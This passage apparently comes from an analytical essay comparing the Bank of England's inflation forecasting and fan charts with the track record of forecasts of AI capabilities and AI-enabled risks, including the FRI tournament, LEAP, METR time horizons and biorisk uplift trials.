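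In August 2023, two years after the forecast that missed the surge, the MPC judged that second-round effects would fade slowly. Real data are messier than this example, and the energy shock hid the signal at first. But the Bank had been warned, which the general defence omits. In 2015 its own evaluators reported signs that it assumed too little persistence after economic shocks, and recommended that it challenge its conventions about how fast shocks unwind. Stockton had already pointed out the one-sided errors in 2012. Broadbent himself conceded that he had overpredicted growth in 2011 and 2012, and that he had no obvious reason to expect a faster recovery than other countries had managed after financial crises.

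The narrowness of the published range is even harder to excuse, because forecasters can allow for a disaster without predicting one. With a central forecast of 2.6% and the error range of the calm years, the chance of growth of −3.3% or worse was less than one in half a million. If the staff had allowed a 5% chance of a crisis year, with average growth of −2% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, their average forecast would have dropped only to about 2.4%, but the chance of an outcome that bad would have risen to about one in 80.

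Ng and Tambalotti (2012), in *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, set out to measure how far the calm years before the recession had made it look nearly impossible. The Bank of England had the same problem. Its evaluators found that its published probabilities may have understated the chance of very low growth and very high inflation, particularly from 2007. A range set in 2021 from the errors of 2015–19 would have been too narrow, since the error at the peak of inflation was nearly 14 times the typical error of 2015–19.

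No one can easily check whether 5% is the right figure. In one of Broadbent's simulations, the true chance of a crisis is 8% a year and a rival forecaster puts it at 4%. Having an even chance of rejecting the rival's estimate takes about 200 years of data. Evidence from other countries reduces the number of years needed, and it was available before 2008. Leaving crises out altogether also assumes a probability, one close to zero.

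### Reading AI risk estimates in this light

Several AI developers and institutes may agree on a risk because they tested the same systems on the same public benchmarks. If the nine experts in Murray and colleagues' study made errors with a correlation of 0.5, they provided less information than two independent experts would have. Simulated experts are a more extreme case because one language model produces all of them. An assessor who wants an independent second opinion needs one based on different evidence, such as incident records or an experiment with human participants.

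A good record in quiet years would also be weak evidence about mechanisms that those years did not test. Murray and colleagues' cyber models leave out defenders' responses. They could match recorded losses for years and still fail in the first year when those responses changed sharply, as models that left out banks did in 2008. Modellers could look for this problem sooner by testing the same model structure on older episodes in which attackers suddenly gained a new tool.

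When an estimate is wrong, assessors can divide the error by source, much as the Bank did. For example, a model might predict 120 successful attacks, from 2,000 attempts with a 6% chance of success, when the outcome is 300 successes from 3,000 attempts. Rerunning the model with the true number of attempts gives 180. So 60 of the 180 unexpected successes came from the number of attempts, and the other 120 came from a success rate of 10% instead of 6%. Changing the success rate first would attribute 80 to the rate and 100 to the attempts, because part of the error comes from the two changes combined. Assessors should therefore choose the order beforehand or report the results for both orders.

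This requires a record of the original assumptions and a count of both failed and successful attacks. Without that count, nobody can tell whether successful attacks rose because attackers became more numerous or more capable, and a developer would not know whether to restrict access to its system or strengthen its safeguards.

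## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

AI risk assessors cannot yet split their errors by source as the Bank of England does, because hardly any of their estimates of harm can be compared with outcomes so far. Forecasts of what AI systems can do are easier to check. A test score or contest result can settle one within months or a few years, and enough have now been settled to form a short record.

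### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions on 172 questions about threats to humanity. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and the others were superforecasters, generalists who had been among the most accurate entrants in earlier geopolitical forecasting tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the predictions with outcomes for the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups had given low probabilities to the AI advances that occurred.

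| AI result | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

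Researchers usually grade probability forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scored 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scored 0.84, both far worse than an answer of 50% would have scored.

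The same advances in language models lay behind all four failures, so the failures are not independent, just as one energy shock can make a dozen inflation forecasts wrong. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions in the tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The Bank of England's forecasts for two and three years ahead have a similar record against an autoregression. Many of the tournament's questions were easy for the simple rules, though,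 because they concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and assuming no change would have been useless for the AI questions.

### The expert panel

The institute's current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has asked the same people five or six questions roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts answered at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement where worry about AI is common, made up 28% of the experts who replied but 14% of those invited. Reweighting the answers to correct for this overrepresentation barely changed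 the results.

Accurate panellists can win prizes. The panel scores probabilities with the Brier score, but many questions ask for a quantity, such as a test score. For these, panellists give a 25th percentile, a median and a 75th percentile. For the 25th and 75th percentiles, the scoring rule penalises overestimates and underestimates differently. If a panellist's 25th percentile is 20 and the outcome is 30, the penalty is a quarter of the gap, or 2.5. If the outcome is 10, the penalty is three quarters of the gap, or 7.5. To minimise her average penalty, a panellist does best to name a value that she thinks has a 25% chance of being too high. Scoring rules that reward panellists for reporting what they believe are called proper.

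Some questions have no official figure to settle them, so the panel's own opinion on the closing date decides them. One such question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The average answer was 23%, which the first report wrongly presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. If every panellist sees a 30% chance that 60% of the panel will choose "rapid" and a 70% chance that only 7% will, the expected share is 23%, but the chance that "rapid" wins a majority is 30%. According to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a blogger who writes as titotal published an analysis of the mistake, and the institute corrected its report.

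Most of LEAP's questions are still open, but some forecasts can already be compared with what happened. The coding forecast below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, and the task length forecast comes from its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The third row is about ForecastBench, the institute's test of how well AI systems forecast. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes the panel's answers.

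| Question | Median forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33%, soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
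| Year in which AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Superforecasters: 2028; experts: 2030; public: 2033 | Roughly level by July 2026 |

The table may exaggerate how much the panel underestimates AI progress. Events can show that a forecast for 2030 was too low at any time before then, but can't show that it was too high until 2030. Early results will therefore contain mostly underestimates, even if the panel has overestimated progress just as often. The tournament's record is less biased in this way because all its questions had closed or been decided, and it also leans toward underestimating AI progress.

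The coding result also rests on only 15 problems, as a commenter on the forecast noted, so the AI system that scored 33% had solved five.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the differences between several AI systems and the superforecasters are now too small to be statistically significant. This does not show that they are equal. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute estimates how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, and that an earlier AI system's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was given. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services. A new round with human forecasters would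 settle most of the argument. The result matters to risk modellers who use language models as simulated experts. However, even full parity on these questions would be little evidence of how well an AI system estimates a step in an attack, because most such estimates can never be checked against an outcome.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

AI Digest surveyed 421 people, recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the respondents' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

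| Question | Starting value | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human experts' score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
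| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

This is a good record on the tests, and much better than the tournament's. The respondents were forecasting one year ahead instead of several, and they knew how fast scores had been rising. Their worst miss was on Cybench, one of the two tests that Murray and colleagues built their cyber risk models on. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents ignored the trend, while others thought AI companies would hesitate to report high scores on a hacking test.

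The revenue error can be split the same way as the Bank's inflation error. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would multiply by 3.4, which would give $21.8 billion from the correct starting figure. So about $6 billion of the $14 billion miss came from the old data, and nearly $9 billion came from revenue growing faster than the respondents expected.

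Forecasters who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected it later, so accuracy on those questions does not indicate which group is right about 2030.

### Two benchmarks that rose quickly

Scores on two later benchmarks have risen so much that a forecast could have been far too high or far too low. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in January 2025, the best AI system scored 8%, and they thought it plausible that scores would pass 50% by the end of that year. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2, though the test was somewhat easier for it because it could use tools, unlike the systems tested in the original paper.

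The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to economic value. It tests AI agents on paid freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues reported a best score of 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for the next best systems in its table. A forecast of the top score therefore depended heavily on whether one system would be ready in time.

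Scores like these tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again near the top. One way to extend such a curve is to assume that the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) double at a steady rate. The table starts from a score of 2.5% and shows the score a year later.

| Time for the odds to double | Score after one year |
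|---|---|
| 6 months | 9% |
| 4 months | 17% |
| 3 months | 29% |
| 2 months | 62% |

Forecasters who agree that progress is exponential and differ by only a month on the doubling time can make forecasts more than 30 percentage points apart. A new benchmark also has no past scores, so forecasters have to estimate its doubling time from other tests.

### The trend in task length

The research group METR measures AI progress on a scale with no maximum score. It times skilled people on software tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates each system's success rate to the logarithm of the human time. A system's "time horizon" is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024.

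LEAP asked about a stricter version, the task length at which a system succeeds 80% of the time. This length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That would require it to double about every seven months, which is METR's long-run rate. At that rate it would pass 8 hours around September 2027. But in answer to a separate question, the median expert expected it to reach 8 hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 2028.

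The experts may have good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as limits on computing power or a shortage of suitable training tasks. They may also have answered the second question without working out what their first answer implied. A central bank's staff would usually catch such a mismatch because they run both numbers through one model. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That result accounted for most of the growth the experts had expected for the year, though one result does not establish a new rate of growth.

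Extending the trend further multiplies any error in the doubling time. A system's time horizon must double nearly six times to go from 3.1 hours to about 167 hours, or a month of work for a person. That happens in September 2029 if each doubling takes seven months, and in April 2028 if each takes four. METR's trend also covers software tasks with a clear measure of success, and a longer horizon on them may not bring the same gain on work whose results are hard to check.

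### Timeline models and their authors

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a narrative scenario published in April 2025. The scenario drew on two models of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One extended METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon was long enough. The other estimated when AI would master a set of research tasks, then added time for the gaps between those tasks and real work. Both models also assumed that AI would speed up AI research along the way.

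The first model assigned much of its probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. In June 2025 titotal published a long critique of this choice. If the first doubling takes five months, the doubling times (5 + 4.5 + 4.05 and so on) add up to 50 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon after 50 months, whatever the starting horizon.

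| | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 5 months | 50 months | 100 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 33 months | 44 months |

Ten extra doublings make the required task about a thousand times longer but delay the forecast by only 11 months on the accelerating curve. The result therefore depends mainly on the 10% figure, which came from judgment, and hardly at all on the data about current systems or the difficulty of the job. Titotal argued that past data gave little support to the accelerating curve. Some acceleration is plausible, since a person who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one, but that argument does not establish how much.

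The researchers corrected parts of the model after the critique, and in December 2025 they replaced it. The new AI Futures Model predicted that coding would be fully automated a few years later than the old one had, mainly because the researchers assumed AI would speed up research less before then. They also publish their own dates beside the model's. The first model's output was December 2028, but Eli Lifland, one of its designers, gave 2030 as his own median. For the second, he moved the median from late 2030 to early 2032 to allow for unknown faults in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

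Adjusting a model's final date to allow for unknown faults works like a central bank's add-factor, except that an add-factor adjusts an equation. The size of the adjustment and the reasons for it are public, unlike those of much central bank judgment, so anyone can check later whether it helped. Its weakness is that there is no obvious way to decide how large it should be. The overrides and revisions have not all moved the dates in the same direction. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, brought his median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's newer results showed faster growth. It is too early to check these dates against outcomes, but a forecast that moves by a year or more every few months is reason to doubt any narrow range around it.

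### Biological risk before and after a milestone

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people would be in 2028. According to the institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

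Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

The overall risk is an average of the risk with the capability and the risk without it, weighted by how likely each case is. The experts put the risk at 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% overall, so they can have given the capability at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, even if they thought the risk without it was zero. (Medians from a group need not obey this rule exactly, but any one person's estimates should.) Taken at face value, their answers meant that the overall estimate should now be five times higher.

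Later forecasters did not make that revision. In a second survey, held after o3's result, 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists gave a median of 0.3% for a slightly broader disaster in the same year, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*. Most of them had not taken part in the first study, and they may have assumed better safeguards. In the first study, one of the raised estimates fell from 1.25% to 0.4% on the assumption that AI systems had strong safeguards and DNA orders were screened. People may also overstate how far a future test result would change their minds. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without asking the original experts again.

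The second survey also asked respondents to predict the results of an experiment that measured uplift directly. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI systems from mid-2025.

| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
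|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help, and the virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts. The percentages correspond to about four successes in the AI group and five in the other, so the trial cannot rule out a modest benefit from AI. It does rule out the median forecast of 27%, because if that had been the true success rate with AI, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes would have been about one in a million.

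AI passed a written virology test sooner than forecasters expected but helped novices with lab work less than they expected. A risk model that predicts when AI will pass such a test, and infers from that how much it will help novices, can be wrong at both steps, and the errors may cancel or compound.

### From capability to harm

A good record of forecasting AI capabilities would be useful to a risk assessor even if it were no guide to harm, because every risk model uses capability as an input. It is harder to tell whether people who forecast capabilities well also deserve more trust when they estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

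Short-term accuracy has so far given little help in settling the dispute between high and low estimates of long-term risk. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Accurate forecasters may still be better at judging catastrophes, but they leaned towards neither high nor low estimates. Parry and colleagues found much the same. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. Estimates varied widely, however. The middle half ran from 0.005% to 1% in the whole group, a 200-fold range, and from 0.01% to 0.725% among the 15.

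One reason to expect a weak link is that someone who predicts test scores well has learned how fast AI systems improve, but not how many attackers there are or how defenders respond. The laboratory trial suggests that test scores can also mislead forecasters about how much AI would help an attacker in practice.

Forecasts of uplift test the middle of the chain, where there is the least evidence, and they may build a track record sooner because researchers can repeat an experiment with newer AI systems. After seeing the trial's result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* now includes uplift in its forecasting questions.

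Forecasters can also say in advance how a result would change their estimate of harm. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If a trial ever gives that result, the same forecasters should answer again. Their new answers would show whether they revise their estimates as they said they would, though not what the true risk is.

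## Fan charts and other ways to show uncertainty

A single central figure gives readers too little information when forecasters disagree widely. Their estimates for a human-caused epidemic in 2028, for example, differed 200-fold. Central banks have tried to show the uncertainty around their forecasts since the 1990s. Their best-known method is the fan chart, which surrounds the central forecast with shaded bands, each covering a stated share of the probability. The Bank of England published its first fan chart in February 1996. In 2024 Bernanke advised the Bank to drop fan charts, and economists have debated his advice since.

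### How the Bank built the chart

From 1993 the Bank published its inflation forecast as a line inside a shaded strip. The strip extended above and below the line by the average size of the Bank's errors over the previous ten years, so inflation should have landed inside it a little over half the time. *The Inflation Report projections* (Britton, Fisher and Whitley, 1998) reports that readers often took the edges of the strip for the highest and lowest possible values, and that they paid too much attention to small movements in the line.

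The fan chart gives a full probability distribution for each quarter ahead. The Bank drew it by choosing a centre, a width and a skew.

The centre of the fan chart is the mode, the most likely outcome. The MPC chose the assumptions it thought most likely, and staff worked out the resulting inflation rate.

The Bank based the width of its fan charts on its forecast errors over the previous ten years, and the MPC could adjust the width if it thought the future more or less uncertain than the past. In the version that Bernanke reviewed, staff used errors since 2004 and gave those from 2020 less weight. The MPC rarely changed the result.

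The skew shows whether inflation is more likely to miss the central forecast on one side than the other. In 1997 several building societies, lenders owned by their customers, became banks and paid their members windfalls. The Bank expected people to spend only a small part of this money in the first year, but thought spending was much more likely to be above that forecast than below it. To quantify such a risk, staff simulated the alternative and the MPC gave it a probability. Suppose higher spending would add 2 percentage points to inflation and the MPC gives it a 20% chance. The product, 0.4 points, is the distance between the mode and the mean, the average of all possible outcomes. When there were several risks, staff added up the products.

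In the original chart, the darkest band held 10% of the probability, and eight pairs of lighter bands took the total to 90%, leaving 10% outside the shading. The bands were red, and *An Assessment of Bank of England and National Institute Inflation Forecast Uncertainties* (Wallis, 2004) records their nickname, the "rivers of blood".

### A worked example

To get a lopsided curve, the Bank joined the left half of one normal curve to the right half of another, and rescaled the halves so that they met at the mode. Statisticians call this a two-piece normal distribution. If the mode is μ, the density at an inflation rate *x* is

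*A* × exp(−(*x* − μ)² / 2σ²),

where σ equals the lower spread σ₁ below the mode and the upper spread σ₂ above it. The constant *A* = 2 / (√(2π) × (σ₁ + σ₂)) makes the probabilities add up to one. The mean is μ + √(2/π) × (σ₂ − σ₁), and the chance of exceeding the mode is σ₂ / (σ₁ + σ₂).

If the mode is 2%, the lower spread is 1 and the upper spread is 1.5, the mean is 2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 2.40%, which matches the 0.4-point skew in the spending example. The chance of inflation above 2% is 1.5/2.5, or 60%. An inflation rate of 4% is 1.33 upper spreads above the mode. A normal variable is more than 1.33 standard deviations above its mean 9.1% of the time, and the rescaling multiplies this by 1.2, so the chance of inflation above 4% is about 11%.

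| | Symmetric curve, spread 1.25 | Skewed curve, spreads 1 and 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely inflation | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Median | 2.00% | 2.32% |
| Mean | 2.00% | 2.40% |
| Chance of inflation above 2% | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of inflation above 4% | 5.5% | 11% |
| Chance of inflation below 0% | 5.5% | 1.8% |

The skew doubles the chance of inflation above 4% and cuts the chance of falling prices by two-thirds, yet the most likely outcome is still 2%, so a newspaper that reports only the mode would describe both forecasts in the same words. Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, objected to centring the chart on the mode for this reason. The authorities defined monetary stability in terms of average inflation over a number of years, which the mode understates if the risks are mostly upward. The mode is the best forecast only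 for someone who regards all misses, large or small, as equally bad.

The MPC sometimes used the skew to express a serious worry. At a November 2022 press conference quoted in Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?*, Deputy Governor Ramsden described a "historically large skew" as the Bank's way of quantifying the upside risk to inflation.

### Testing the bands

To test a fan chart's calibration, a researcher finds each outcome's percentile in the forecast distribution. In the skewed example, an inflation outcome of 4% is at the 89th percentile. Over a long run of well-calibrated forecasts, a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of the distribution. If too many outcomes fall in the middle, the bands were too wide, and if too many fall at the ends, the bands were too narrow.

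Wallis first ran such tests in *Chi-squared tests of interval and density forecasts* and found the Bank's forecasts for the current quarter well calibrated, but those for a year ahead less so. By 2004 he had 22 year-ahead forecasts. Fifteen outcomes fell in the central half of the forecast distribution, compared with an expected eleven. The forecasts were right on average, but their errors had a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points, while the Bank had assumed about 0.59, so the bands were about 40% too wide.

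This is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if all 22 outcomes were independent, a perfectly calibrated chart would put 15 or more in the central half about 7% of the time. The outcomes were not independent, because successive year-ahead forecasts overlap. The Bank of England's *Assessing the MPC's fan charts* (2005) also noted that the small sample made it hard to tell forecasting ability from luck.

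The National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), a British research institute, made a larger mistake of the same kind. For several years its year-ahead forecasts assumed that errors would have a standard deviation of between 1.67 and 2 points, but the actual standard deviation was 0.37. NIESR had based its assumption on errors going back to 1982, when inflation was higher and less stable. In 2002 it moved the starting date to 1994, and the assumed standard deviation fell to 0.71.

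Wallis concluded that both institutions should narrow their bands further, but also warned that past errors are a good guide to future ones only if the economy stays much the same. The conclusion was reasonable on the evidence of 2004, but from 2007 the Bank's charts may already have understated the chance of extreme outcomes, and narrower bands would have made this worse.

Later studies disagree partly because they cover different years and parts of the distribution. *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) cites a 2007 study by Dowd, which found that the Bank had overstated the chance of inflation leaving its target range. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) tested 45 forecasts and rejected calibration where the Bank put the chance of inflation exceeding a given rate between 13% and 26%.

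Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, compared the fan charts with quantile regressions, using forecasts from 2004 onwards. A quantile regression estimates a chosen point in the distribution of outcomes under given conditions, such as the inflation rate with a 5% chance of being exceeded, whereas an ordinary regression estimates the average. In their model for inflation, that point depends on recent inflation, people's expectations, the labour market, financial conditions and oil prices. The width and skew of the forecast therefore change with the data, without a committee having to set them.

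The Bank's inflation charts passed all three joint tests of calibration and were more accurate than the regressions at most horizons and in most parts of the distribution. For output growth, the charts failed two of the three tests and the regressions failed all three. The regressions did better than the charts on extreme outcomes for growth, although the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the charts did better on inflation. Aikman and colleagues are still refining their models, so these results may change. For now, they suggest that the Bank's mixture of past errors and judgment worked at least as well for inflation as a purely statistical method.

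Forecasts can pass a calibration test over twenty years despite a bad period. Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, point out that the percentiles can look evenly spread if forecasts are too low for a while and then too high. Repeating an ordinary test every quarter does not solve the problem, because someone who tests often enough will eventually get a false alarm.

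The method works like a series of fair bets against the forecaster. Suppose a chart gives a 10% chance that inflation will land outside its bands, and a sceptic thinks the chance is 30%. She starts with £1 and stakes everything she has each quarter. If inflation lands outside the bands, her money triples (0.3/0.1), and if it lands inside, she keeps 78% of it (0.7/0.9). If the chart is well calibrated, she makes nothing on average, and her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most one in 20. Three misses in a row would give her £27, which is strong evidence against the chart no matter how often she has checked her total. This simple version applies to forecasts one period ahead, and forecasts over longer horizons need a correction because they overlap.

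Grob and colleagues tried the method on statistical models of inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. Calibration failures clustered in certain periods, such as the financial crisis in the United States and the inflation surge in the euro area. Bayesian vector autoregressions tended to produce overconfident forecasts, while simpler models, including one that predicts no change in inflation, were generally well calibrated.

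### Bernanke's case against the charts

Bernanke accepted past errors as a starting point for the fan charts' width, though they don't account for changes in the economy or in how the Bank forecasts. His main complaint was that the MPC adjusted the width and skew with little or no supporting data, as far as he could tell from interviews and from watching a forecast round. The charts therefore gave a false sense of precision.

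Bernanke also found that the Bank did not adjust the charts for inflation, growth and unemployment together. If a war makes both high inflation and a recession more likely, the MPC should skew the inflation chart upward and the growth chart downward. Doing this properly would take hundreds of simulations with different combinations of shocks, which he considered impractical. The difficulty comes partly from the Bank's old software. Statistical models that produce thousands of draws, each covering several variables, already capture how those variables move together.

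Finally, few people seemed to use the fan charts. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed thought the charts did little to communicate uncertainty, and news reports rarely showed them. He recommended replacing the charts with a record of past errors, a written discussion of the risks and a few alternative scenarios.

The Bank accepted all his recommendations, but other central banks have mostly kept their charts. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, surveyed 25 institutions. Almost three-quarters of them published fan charts in 2025, only slightly fewer than in 2019.

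BIS also objects that large shocks cause large errors, so staff who calculate the width from those errors will then publish bands so wide that they convey little. The Bank was judging how much a shock should widen the bands when it gave 2020 a lower weight. Mitchell and Weale (2023), in *Censored density forecasts*, propose counting how often outcomes fall outside a central range while ignoring how far outside. Their forecasts did better than the MPC's official ones after shocks such as the financial crisis and the pandemic.

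The other objection is that a fan chart cannot show two separate likely outcomes. Suppose inflation is equally likely to be close to 2%, if a price shock fades, or close to 6%, if the shock sets off a wage spiral, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points around each. The average is 4%, but the chance of inflation between 3.5% and 4.5% is only about 2%. A single normal curve with the same mean and overall standard deviation would put that chance at 19%, and its darkest band would cover the least likely outcomes between the two peaks. Britton and colleagues had allowed for a chart with two humps, but the Bank's standard curve has only one.

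### An experiment with readers

In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that fan charts communicate little. They first showed inflation forecasts in different formats to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. The formats included a single line, a fan chart, a plain range, a box plot, a speedometer-style dial, and a plot of nine dots, each showing one forecaster's best guess.

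About 80% of the public participants could identify the most likely inflation rate in every format. The formats differed much more when participants had to give the probability that inflation would fall within a given range. Half of the public participants answered correctly with a fan chart, about 42% with a box plot or dial, and 17% with a plain range. They found the single line easiest to understand and the fan chart second easiest. The dial did slightly better than the fan chart on a combined score for accuracy, but the public found it the hardest to understand. The experts ranked the formats similarly, but McMahon and colleagues recruited them through personal contacts, so they may not be typical.

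The second experiment, with 1,600 participants, tested what happens after a forecast fails. Participants saw 12 years of inflation in a simulated economy and made their own forecasts. They then saw the central bank's forecast, either as a line or as a fan chart, and could revise their answers. Next they learned the first year's inflation, which differed from the bank's forecast by a randomly chosen amount, and revised again. Finally they saw an updated forecast from the bank.

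| Stage | Participants within 0.5 points of the best possible two-year forecast |
|---|---|
| Before seeing the bank's forecast | 65% |
| After seeing it | 90% |
| After the bank's miss | 65% |
| After the bank's updated forecast | 84% |

One miss undid almost all the influence that the bank's forecast had gained, but the fan chart limited this damage. At first, people who saw the chart stayed 0.03 points further from the bank's forecast than those who saw only a line. After a large upward miss that took inflation away from the bank's longer-term forecast, they were 0.25 points closer. On these two figures alone, the chart's benefit outweighs its initial disadvantage if such a miss follows at least one forecast in eight. Averaged over all kinds of miss, however, the chart made no clear difference, and its benefit was no longer statistically significant once the bank had updated its forecast.

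The experiment also measured how uncertain people felt. When asked for a range that would almost certainly contain inflation, they gave one about 0.8 times as wide as the range that had contained the middle half of past outcomes. Seeing a chart that covered 90% of the probability widened their ranges by about 0.1 times the width of that middle half, while a chart that covered 70% had little effect. Even the wider ranges were far narrower than 2.4 times the middle half, the width needed to hold 90% of a normal distribution. Part of the gap may come from the payment scheme, which rewarded narrower ranges.

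These results only partly answer Bernanke's claim that the public gets little from a fan chart. His interviewees said that people rarely see the charts, whereas participants in an experiment have to look at them. The simulated bank's bands were also correct by design, which the real Bank could never guarantee. Most importantly, the second experiment compared the fan chart with a line without bands, not with the words, scenarios and record of past errors that Bernanke had proposed. A chart covering 70% of the probability protected the bank's credibility about as well as one covering 90%, so McMahon and colleagues suggest that admitting uncertainty matters more than measuring it exactly. If so, a clear sentence about past errors might also work, and researchers should test whether it does.

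### Why width is easier to defend than skew

Taylor, the MPC member who criticised the market path for interest rates, defends the fan chart but accepts much of Bernanke's criticism of its contents. In his view, the chart gained a bad reputation because the central forecast and the skew were sometimes wrong, and because the Bank mixed statistics on past errors with improvised judgments. The chart also had no companion tool for extreme events. He thinks the Bank can improve all of this without giving up the chart.

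In *Communicating Uncertainty in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2026), Stephen Millard of NIESR found that his institute's charts had not captured its past errors well. He still recommends starting from past errors and then adjusting the width with survey measures of uncertainty. But he sees no convincing way to decide how large a skew should be.

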